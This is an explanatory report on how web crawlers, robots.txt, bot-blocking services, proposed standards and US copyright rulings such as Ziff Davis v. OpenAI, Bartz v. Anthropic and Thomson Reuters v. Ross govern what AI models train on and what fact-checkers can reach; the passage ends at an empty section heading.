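# How copyright law and crawling rules shape what AI models learn and what fact-checkers can reach

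## How does a web page reach an AI model, and what can stop it?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on very large amounts of text, much of it from web pages that other people wrote. The chatbots also open web pages while answering questions. In both cases, a program first copies the page. Copyright law limits copying, and website owners can also try to keep programs out, with measures ranging from a text file of requests to a login screen.

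Most of these means are older than chatbots. Search engines have copied web pages since the 1990s, and site owners tolerated it because the engines sent them visitors. In September 2024 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that considers the internet's long-term design, brought publishers, engineers and AI companies together to discuss how AI has upset this arrangement. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records that several participants saw no such benefit for publishers when crawlers collect text for training. Publishers who see no benefit have a reason to restrict access to their sites. These limits may skew what models learn, because some kinds of source drop out of training while others stay. They may also weaken the checks on what models say, because the people and programs that check claims need to read the web too.

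### From the page into training

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a hospital's debts. The article's first route to an AI model is through a crawler, or bot, which is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, downloads each page and adds the links it finds to the list. The crawler may belong to an AI company, which keeps its own copy of the article, or to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away.

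Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. That is only part of the web, so Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, prioritises sites close to the centre of the web's network of links, which favours a national newspaper over a village one. The archive keeps each page as the server sent it, plus a plain-text version, and Common Crawl describes the raw files as "immutable once written". A newspaper that blocks CCBot today therefore protects its future articles, but if CCBot fetched the hospital story last spring, that copy would ordinarily stay in last spring's file.

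A raw crawl is full of spam, menus and repeated text, so developers filter it before they use it. The result is a training corpus, the text a model learns from before release. Google built one called C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made FineWeb in 2024 with more refined filters. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examines C4 and two other corpora from the same archive, RefinedWeb and Dolma, whose makers removed duplicate pages, low-quality pages and personal details such as addresses. Any of these filters could remove the hospital article. If forty sites ran the same news agency text, the duplicate filter might keep another site's copy. The newspaper's refusal would then achieve little, because its robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that may visit its site, does not apply to copies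 on other sites.

More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from filtered Common Crawl data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. The count stops at 2023, so it doesn't measure how much the newest models rely on companies' own crawls instead.

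During training, the model works through the corpus in small pieces and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next piece. Afterwards, the model does not contain the article as a file that anyone could open or delete. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop saw this as a serious difficulty, because a model cannot set aside part of its training data for a particular task and nobody can identify which pages a given answer drew on. A condition such as "non-commercial use only" therefore has to take effect before training, and a refusal that arrives later affects only the next model. To comply, the developer can leave the article out or train a separate model for every combination of conditions that publishers attach.

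### From the page into an answer

The second route starts when a reader asks a chatbot a question, such as whether the hospital is solvent. In this case, the model finished its training before the article appeared. Software around the model turns the question into a search query and searches an index, which is a searchable store of crawled pages. It then gives the model the question and the text of the best matches, and the model writes its answer from that text, usually with links. Engineers call the fetching step retrieval, and a product that works this way is an answer engine.

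The index may belong to a different company from the one that built the model. Software can query another company's index through a paid service called a search API. Google offers developers a service that lets its own Gemini models answer from Google's search results.

When the index has an old copy of the page or none, or when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, a user-triggered fetcher opens the live page. Fetching the article this way does not change the model's internal numbers. If the newspaper later blocks the fetcher, the chatbot can no longer use the live page in its answers, but a model that trained on the article keeps whatever it learned.

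### Three kinds of bot

AI companies now run separate bots for training, search and user requests, so a site owner can admit one and refuse another. OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages for training. According to OpenAI's documentation, a site owner who refuses it indicates that the site's content should not be used for training. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search function. A site that refuses this bot will not appear in search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a plain link to it. ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to a user's request, and OpenAI warns that for this reason "robots.txt rules may not apply". By contrast, a site owner who disables Anthropic's equivalent, Claude-User, prevents Claude from retrieving the site's pages to answer a user's question.

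The table shows the main names. Most come from the list that Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues compiled for a survey of company websites, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). The newer Google-Agent comes from Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation.

| Operator | Training | Search index | User-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
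| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | none listed | none listed |

The columns overlap. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Google-Extended is a name in robots.txt rather than a bot. Site owners can use it to limit some AI uses of the pages Googlebot fetches, but other AI uses remain tied to search. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that Googlebot serves both search and AI products, so a newspaper that wants to appear in Google's results cannot block it. CCBot raises a similar problem because researchers whose work has nothing to do with AI training also use its archive.

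### What can stop the article

A well-behaved crawler reads robots.txt before anything else, but the file is only a request. The standard that defines it, the RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and the file cannot block a crawler that ignores them. Until recently a site owner also had to list each company's bot by name. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that they would honour one shared entry against AI training. Anthropic began recognising it the same day and is extending it across its services. Microsoft will follow on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI has promised only "the coming months". OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls this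 a "voluntary effort". The entry is meant for training, but Google will also apply it to Gemini answers that cite web pages.

Terms of service are the conditions that a site owner publishes for visitors. They can forbid a particular use, such as training, which the older robots.txt rules have no way to express. Longpre and colleagues observe that most crawlers ignore the terms, though they may offer a route to legal enforcement. In practice the terms work as a request, and they give the site owner a legal right only where a court finds that they bind the crawler's operator.

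Bot-blocking services from companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai inspect each request before it reaches a site, and refuse or challenge those that seem to come from programs. OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot open to check robots.txt first and then any bot-blocking service, because either can stop a bot that the other lets through. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts AI bots into crawlers for training, search bots for indexing, and assistants for user requests.

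Default settings matter because many site owners never change them. More than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, which planned to block training bots and agents on pages with advertising for new sites from 15 September 2026, unless the owner decides otherwise, according to Chowdhury. Blocking also depends on identifying the bot, which can give a false name. To help sites check, OpenAI publishes the network addresses its bots use, and Google is experimenting with cryptographic signatures. Sites may still admit dishonest bots and block honest ones that are unknown to them.

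Paywalls can also stop crawlers, but some are weak. A newspaper's server may withhold the text until the reader logs in, or it may send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it. In the second case, a crawler that never runs the script receives everything. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts a November 2025 report by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive contains millions of news articles for which readers normally have to pay. Common Crawl replied that the report made several "false and misleading claims". Section 1201 of the United States copyright statute can reinforce a paywall because it prohibits bypassing an access control, a technical measure that controls who or what can open a work.

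Copyright covers the hospital article whether or not the newspaper tries to block crawlers. It does not prevent a crawler from fetching the page, but it lets the publisher demand removal or sue over the copies, including copies that an answer engine makes. Some publishers have sent such demands to Common Crawl, which keeps a public registry of them. In the United States, however, fair use permits some copying without permission. In the European Union, an exception for text and data mining permits copying for automated analysis, but it does not apply to commercial users if the rightsholder has opted out by stating that the work may not be used this way. A line in robots.txt may therefore have legal force in one country and none in another. When Cloudflare introduced its own robots.txt signals for search, AI input and AI training, it noted that they might have legal force in some jurisdictions.

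Contracts also create legal rights, and they can grant access to a page or restrict it. Under a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its content, usually for payment, and may let that company's bots through a barrier that blocks all others. The deal can also allow the company to quote the content in answers but forbid training on it. No web protocol could enforce that distinction once the page has left the server, as Chowdhury concedes of the access system the paper proposes. The publisher has to rely on the contract, which binds only the parties to it.

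### Who checks the answers

A verifier is a person or program that checks a claim against outside sources. A human fact-checker who doubts a chatbot's statement about the hospital looks for the accounts, the original article and any later correction, usually through search engines and web archives, which both rely on crawlers. People can also buy a subscription or telephone the hospital, but they work slowly, and their tools often fetch pages automatically. Pinpoint, a Google research tool for journalists, has its own fetcher that retrieves pages when a user requests them.

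Automated fact-checking systems depend more heavily on machine access. A typical system splits a text into separate claims, turns each claim into a query for a search API, opens the top results, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. It can find only what the search index contains, and it has to get past a site's barriers each time it opens a full page. A system that checks claims against a fixed database avoids this problem but can check only claims the database covers. Answer engines that cite sources let readers do some of the checking, but an engine that cannot open the hospital article has to cite something else or answer without it.

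Auditors who examine what went into a model also need crawled material. To find out how website owners' rules had changed, Longpre and colleagues collected monthly copies of robots.txt files and terms from January 2016 to April 2024 for the sites behind three open corpora. The copies came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and the researchers had to leave out any site it had no copy of.

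Few of the layers provide for such users. Robots.txt addresses bots by name, so a newspaper cannot admit fact-checkers as a class. A small fact-checking tool also looks much like any other unknown program to a bot-blocking service. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop expected "collateral damage" of this sort when publishers block crawlers that serve several purposes. Licensing can make access more unequal. An AI company that has paid the newspaper may answer from the hospital article, while an independent program built to check the answer cannot open it.

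## Does robots.txt bind anyone?

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when site owners wanted a way to admit helpful crawlers and turn away disruptive ones. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, codified the convention as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The standard specifies how crawlers should read the file but does not require them to obey it. American courts had said little about whether the law requires obedience until December 2025, when a federal judge in New York rejected one argument that it does.

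### Reading the file

Suppose the newspaper with the hospital article wants ChatGPT's search to find its pages but does not want OpenAI to train on them. It could put this file at the top level of its website, where crawlers look for it:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The first line names the bot the next rule addresses. A program sends this name, its user-agent, with each request for a page. The slash on the second line stands for every address on the site, so the newspaper is asking GPTBot to fetch nothing. The next block admits OAI-SearchBot everywhere except the drafts folder, because the longer address takes priority where two rules conflict. The asterisk stands for every bot the file does not name. A named bot follows only its own block, so the newspaper has to write the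 drafts rule twice to cover OAI-SearchBot too. The last line asks bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, which many sites request although RFC 9309 does not include it.

Robots.txt files are easy to misread. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the software Longpre and colleagues first used to interpret them had an error rate of about 10%. Longpre's team has since corrected the errors.

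The newspaper can separate training from search only because OpenAI gives the two bots different names. Meta used the same two names for training and for its assistant, so a site could not refuse one use and allow the other. Meta's documentation lists a separate bot for user requests, but Liu and colleagues never observed it. Apple offers a special name, Applebot-Extended, for refusing training, and Google has a similar one.

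Robots.txt has no way to verify that a bot gives its real name, and a new rule does not affect copies already made. The newspaper also cannot use the file to offer its archive for training at a price, because the only instructions available are "allow" and "disallow".

### Which bots obey

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt file of a busy university website every two weeks in early 2025. The original file left almost everything open. Later versions set a 30-second delay between pages, then restricted bots to one folder, and finally banned them from the whole site. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, kept their access throughout. The average share of each bot's behaviour that complied fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the folder restriction and 26% for the complete ban.

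That fall partly reflects the choice of rules. A bot that visits rarely will leave 30 seconds between pages anyway, and the researchers counted a single visit as compliance. Only six of the common bots they compared kept to the delay significantly more after the rule was introduced. The complete ban is a better test, because a bot passes only if it requests nothing except robots.txt. AI training bots scored 77% on it, while headless browsers, which run without a screen and are popular with scrapers, scored 1%.

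Liu and colleagues tested named AI bots on two small websites they had built, one banning all crawlers and the other banning AI bots by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI bots visited unprompted, and seven complied. The table compares some of their results with those from the university site.

| Bot | Operator | University site: score under a complete ban | Purpose-built sites |
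|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Complied |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Complied |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Complied |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% | Complied when asked to open a page |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Complied |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | Did not comply |

The two studies disagree about Applebot, possibly because the university's file still admitted Googlebot, and some crawlers follow Googlebot's rules when a file does not mention them. Despite GPTBot's perfect score, about 70% of its requests went outside the permitted folder when the university opened only one. Kim and colleagues could not see whether bots were working from stored copies of an older file. Fifteen of the 47 bots in the complete-ban test never opened robots.txt while the ban was in force. Across a wider set of sites, fewer than 40%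 of AI assistants and AI search bots checked the file again within a week, whereas Google's guidance is to check daily.

Compliance was much worse among small operators. Liu and colleagues asked apps in ChatGPT's store to open test pages, and identified 23 crawlers that outside companies ran for those apps. Twenty of the crawlers never requested robots.txt, and only one read it properly and complied.

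Some bots also disguise their identity. Kim and colleagues counted 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name. All but 33 came from one Google network, and those 33 came from more than 20 others, including Russian and Spanish telecoms companies. The university's own defences had probably removed other suspect requests before the researchers could count them. Chowdhury recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared bots and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its named crawler.

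These results are more than a year old, and a company can stop cooperating at any time. When Kim and colleagues ran their test, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt, but it no longer makes that promise.

### Who can edit it

Many people who might want to refuse AI training cannot easily do so. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three-quarters of those who had never heard of it said they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists with their own websites who already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how.

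The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of them on commercial hosting services. Among the main services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a button for refusing AI bots, which 49 of its 293 artists had switched on. The researchers recruited survey respondents through artists' own networks, so the survey may overstate how strongly artists in general object. Even so, a site without a rule against GPTBot may belong to someone who objects to training and has never seen the setting.

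### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, which publishes more than 45 titles and brands, including Mashable, CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI for copying its articles. It alleged that GPTBot had collected some of them from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. Besides its copyright claims, Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was an access control and that OpenAI had violated Section 1201 by ignoring it. If that argument had succeeded, crawlers that ignored any site's Disallow rules would have been breaking federal law.

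Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the Section 1201 claim on 15 December 2025, the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation according to Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman's blog. Under the statute, an access control must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before someone can access the work, as a password does. Stein found no such requirement in robots.txt and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". A crawler can reach the page by ignoring the file, and Stein also held that ignoring it is not circumvention.

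Ziff Davis tried again with stronger allegations. It argued that reputable operators set their bots to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused to allow the amended claim because, even on those facts, the file stops only a bot whose maker has chosen to obey it. To test the legal argument, Stein assumed the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that OpenAI did this. GPTBot obeyed a complete ban on one university site in early 2025, but that does not show whether it obeyed the files on Ziff Davis's sites.

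Ziff Davis can still pursue its copyright claims, and a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that Stein interpreted only the wording of Section 1201. Goldman, a law professor, searched a database of American cases and found only 17 that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. The *Toronto Star* and other publishers have made a similar argument against OpenAI in Ontario under a comparable Canadian statute. Barriers that withhold a page raise a separate question under Section 1201.

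### Contract and trespass

A site owner might argue that robots.txt forms a contract. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, a 2025 article by Chien-Yi Chang and Xin He, argues that under certain conditions the file can create a unilateral contract, which people accept by doing something instead of signing. The site owner would offer its pages on stated terms, and the crawler's operator would accept by crawling.

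Treating robots.txt as a contract offer makes more sense when the file grants limited access than when it refuses access. "Disallow: /" offers GPTBot nothing, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could accept an offer by disobeying it. Notice is also a problem, because American courts are reluctant to enforce website terms that nobody clicked to accept, unless the visitor knew or should have known about them. An operator whose bot never opens robots.txt can deny actual knowledge, though a judge might reply that anyone who runs a crawler knows to look there.

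Contract claims have fared better where the scraper had agreed to terms. LinkedIn won its contract claim against hiQ, a data company that had accepted a user agreement forbidding automated collection. In its June 2025 suit against Anthropic, Reddit argues more broadly that its user agreement applies to every visitor, including bots. It also alleges that Anthropic disregarded robots.txt. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts, so it relies on contract and related claims.

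Trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's movable property, can apply to servers. Chang and He argue that robots.txt can serve as notice for such claims, since a crawler operator who knows the site has refused access cannot easily claim to have had permission. But the site owner also has to show that the crawler damaged or impaired the system. Copying the hospital article overnight would not meet that test, though a bot that knocks a small site offline might.

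The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is no easier to use. In *hiQ*, a federal appeals court reasoned that a page open to the public probably needs no authorisation, so scraping it is not access "without authorization". The Supreme Court has described computer access as a gate that is either up or down. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that scrapers will cite the grass comparison to argue that robots.txt is not a gate.

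Copyright law may also block some of these claims. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim because federal copyright law displaces state claims that protect equivalent rights, and a contract claim based only on copying could face the same objection. For an ordinary public page in the United States, robots.txt is most useful as evidence that the owner objected. To have a case, the owner must still show that the visitor had signed up, that the crawling damaged a server, or that the copying infringed copyright. European Union law can give a machine-readable refusal more weight.

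### Preference signals and terms.txt

The IETF is trying to let site owners express preferences about how a page is used as well as who can access it. The newspaper could then admit Common Crawl's bot for archiving and still refuse AI training. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page lists Nottingham and Krishnan, who wrote the 2024 workshop report, as chairs of the working group. *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop*, by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news publishers, names Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Cloudflare and Common Crawl among the organisations that sent people to a drafting session in London.

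The IETF group has been slow to agree on categories of AI use. *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025), an account of the talks by the European think tank Open Future, describes a dispute over whether to include a broad category for AI use after training. The chairs narrowed the first version to make progress. By October 2025, Open Future reported, the group was considering categories based on what a system produces instead of what goes into it. Search was particularly hard to categorize. One participant argued, according to the group's notes, that people care less about whether a tool counts as search than about whether it competes with their work or assists a reader.

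In August 2026, the vocabulary was in its seventh revision and a companion draft set out how to attach the preferences to robots.txt, but neither was a standard yet. The group's charter excludes enforcement and checks on identity, so a finished standard would still depend on crawlers' cooperation. The shared entry against training that the large AI companies backed in October 2026 also depends on that cooperation.

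A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for sites to verify a bot's identity. The bot signs each request, and the site checks the signature against a cryptographic key that the bot's operator publishes. Verification does not give the bot permission to read anything. The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

Under Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal, published the same month, a site would post a file that sets separate terms for search, training, user requests, archiving and research. In Chowdhury's example, search bots and archives read ordinary articles free, and a training bot pays $0.002 a page. A bot would identify itself by signing a request that states its purpose. The server would check the signature and the terms, then return the page with a signed receipt, ask for payment, or refuse.

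Unlike robots.txt, this system can withhold a page. Chowdhury's prototype added at most 0.65 milliseconds to each request, although it has not handled real traffic. The signature proves who declared a purpose, but not that the declaration was true. The server also cannot force a scraper to sign. The example file leaves ordinary articles open to unsigned requests because human readers send those too, so a bot that poses as a reader can get the articles without paying.

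### Bills against disguised bots

New York lawmakers have tried to deter crawlers from disguising themselves. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9934A* (2026) defines a crawler as almost any software that accesses a website, and covers visits to news organisations. The Assembly version requires a crawler to disclose its identity and purpose, including through an accurate user-agent. According to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves*, operators would have to disclose every use they could make of the content, but the bill sets no technical format for the disclosure.

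Under the bill, a crawler that fails to disclose these things is a "stealth crawler", and it would be illegal to use one in a way that burdens a news site or harms it economically. A publisher could ask a court for a subpoena to identify the operator, then seek an injunction and damages. The bill does not make robots.txt binding, because a bot that gives its real name and purpose and then ignores a Disallow line is not a stealth crawler.

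Both houses had passed the bill by 5 June 2026, and it was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in early August. The law firm Clark Hill said in June that it expected no action before the November election (*New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers*, 2026). A similar federal bill reached the House of Representatives in late July. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote that bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. In Britain, supporters were drafting the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill in June. Tobitt (2026) judged in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* that it was unlikely to pass without government backing but might influence other legislation.

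The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes much of this work. It fears that sites will use verified identity to admit only approved bots and charge the rest, which would exclude archives, researchers and small companies. At the training price in Chowdhury's example, a crawl the size of Common Crawl's October 2026 archive would cost about $4.3 million. EFF also objects that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries.

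EFF and other civil society groups asked Hochul to veto the New York bill, arguing that some investigations depend on anonymous crawling. *The Markup*, a non-profit news site, presented its crawlers to Amazon as ordinary Firefox browsers to see whether the company favoured its own brands in search results. ProPublica simulated an Amazon customer for a similar investigation. Both cases show why a watchdog may need to hide its identity, but the bill would cover neither, because Amazon's shop is not a news source. It would be more likely to affect a researcher who studied how news sites treat different readers. NetChoice, a technology trade group, adds that publishers could obtain a subpoena before filing a lawsuit and would not have to prove actual injury.

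Publishers reply that they cannot block or bargain with a bot they cannot identify. The News/Media Alliance complains of bots that disguise themselves as human visitors, and regards disclosure as the first step towards a working market for news content. The newspaper company CNHI reports that bots raise publishers' costs and that, according to New York news organisations that supported the bill, non-human visitors account for more than half the traffic at some news sites.

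Chowdhury answers EFF's wider objection by arguing that sites already shut out archives and researchers because robots.txt gives them no way to make exceptions by purpose. A file with separate entries for research and archiving would let willing publishers make those exceptions. Neither the proposal nor the New York bill would require publishers to make them, and a fact-checking program that identified itself honestly would be easier for publishers to refuse.

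## Does United States copyright law allow copying for training and for answers?

Ignoring robots.txt may not break American law, but a crawler that does so still makes a copy, and copyright restricts copying. AI companies defend their copies as fair use. Two federal judges in California accepted that defence for chatbot training in 2025, though they disagreed about why. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected it for a legal search tool. A judge in New York is now considering training and retrieval in a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft.

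### Facts, expression and the four factors

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts it conveys. If a newspaper reports that a hospital owes $40 million, anyone may repeat the figure, even if a reporter spent six months finding it. The newspaper still owns the reporter's wording and any original selection and arrangement of the details. A crawler has to copy the whole page to get the figure, so a developer who wants only the facts still needs a defence for the copy.

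Section 107 of the copyright statute lists four factors that a court must weigh when deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use, for which judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original. AI companies say the purpose of training is to learn how language works, while publishers say the finished product is a machine that writes for readers. The Supreme Court made this test stricter in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had made from a photograph. A magazine paid to print the portrait, and the Court held that this served much the same purpose as the photograph, so Warhol's new style was not enough to make the first factor favor fair use.

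The second factor is the nature of the work. News reports get less protection than novels, which helps developers who train models on journalism. The third is how much was copied relative to the purpose of the copying. Developers copy whole articles for training, but argue that readers see little or none of the text.

The fourth factor, the effect on the market for the work, causes the most disagreement. A model might repeat an article to people who would otherwise have paid for it. The publisher might lose a licence fee from the developer. Or the model might produce so much competing text that demand for the originals falls, a harm lawyers call market dilution.

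### Bartz v. Anthropic

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit by authors against Anthropic. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the company allegedly downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It also bought books in bulk, mostly second-hand, took them apart and scanned them. Anthropic allegedly kept both the downloaded and the scanned copies in a permanent "research library" and used it for training. The authors did not allege that Claude had given any user infringing text.

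Alsup analysed training separately from the library, and purchased books separately from pirated ones.

| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
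| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup compared training the model to a person reading many books to become a writer. He found that Anthropic reasonably needed a large quantity of good text, even though it did not need any particular book. The authors who sued argued that Claude would cause "an explosion of competing works" and that they had lost licensing fees. Alsup declined to count either as a harm under the fourth fair use factor.

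Judge Alsup's ruling on piracy did not decide whether a developer infringes copyright by pirating a book, training on it at once and then deleting it. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he called pirating a book that is for sale "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even in that situation. But he added that the case did not depend on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them.

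Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in American history according to LexisNexis. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the remaining claims concerned the pirated books, and the sum is a poor guide to what training rights are worth. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning on training in that case.

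Crawled web pages do not fit neatly into Alsup's categories. The newspaper's server sends the hospital article to anyone who requests it, so a company that crawls it has not pirated it the way Anthropic pirated books, but it has not bought a copy either.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same California court, ruled on a similar suit over Meta's Llama models. Meta won on fair use, though other issues in the case were left for trial. *Copywrong*, by the law firm MBHB, points out that Chhabria, unlike Alsup, did not treat pirated copies as a separate problem. He considered the downloads part of the training because Meta had downloaded the books for that purpose.

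Chhabria's view of market harm was much less favourable to developers. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) reports that he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI-written works could flood the market. In the ruling, he treated such dilution as a harm that could defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had not produced adequate evidence of it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* notes that he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the holding as "usually not fair use" and says Meta won only because of "poor lawyering" on the other side.

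The two rulings reach the same result but conflict on the point most likely to decide the next case. Both judges also called training highly transformative. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes this as a developing judicial consensus for general-purpose models, but the firm has represented OpenAI, and two trial judges in one district are a small sample.

Dilution is also easier to imagine for some kinds of writing than for others. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can produce more of them without new information, and readers may not mind, but it can't work out what a hospital owes until somebody reports it. A newspaper could still lose readers to machine-written explainers, but its reporting is more exposed to a product that fetches today's article and passes on the contents.

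### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training considered a much smaller system. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, adds headnotes to court opinions, each a short summary of one point of law. The opinions are not under copyright, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine that answered plain-English questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

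Ross hired the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos for training the engine. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The engine showed Ross's customers only the opinions, not the headnotes. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts one by one and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

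On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Bibas's decision against Ross. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", meaning that the court could set aside talk about the future of AI and ask two familiar questions: whether the headnotes were original, and whether Ross had used them fairly. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also used the same headnotes to train its own AI search function.

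Ross's best argument was that it had used the headnotes only inside the training process. The court gave this little weight because it considered training an "intermediate step" towards a competing research platform and the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

How far this ruling applies to chatbots is debatable. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) noted other differences in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, writing that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the other suits and that Ross competed more directly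 with the copyright owner. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, takes the opposite view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

Both readings can be right about different products. The Third Circuit judged the training by the service it was for. A court that followed the same method could still find that training a general-purpose model to write code and letters is fair use, because such a model does not substitute for a newspaper the way Ross substituted for Westlaw. An answer engine that tells people the morning's news looks much more like Ross.

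Authors Alliance, a non-profit that generally favours broad fair use, objects to the ruling on both questions. The full title of its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) adds that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Under the merger doctrine, when people can express an idea in only a few ways, nobody can own the wording. The opinion's own facts give the merger objection some force. Under Westlaw's guidelines, editors generally follow the court's language and put accuracy first, which leaves little room for variety. The court answered that the editors still chose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to put them concisely, and that copyright needs only a "creative spark". The dispute matters to anyone who compiles short, accurate statements of what other documents contain, as many fact-checking databases do.

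The Third Circuit is open to some copying of legal text. In April 2026, it found that a company called UpCodes was probably making fair use when it copied text word for word to tell people what the law was. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* contrasts that finding with the Ross case.

### The cases against OpenAI

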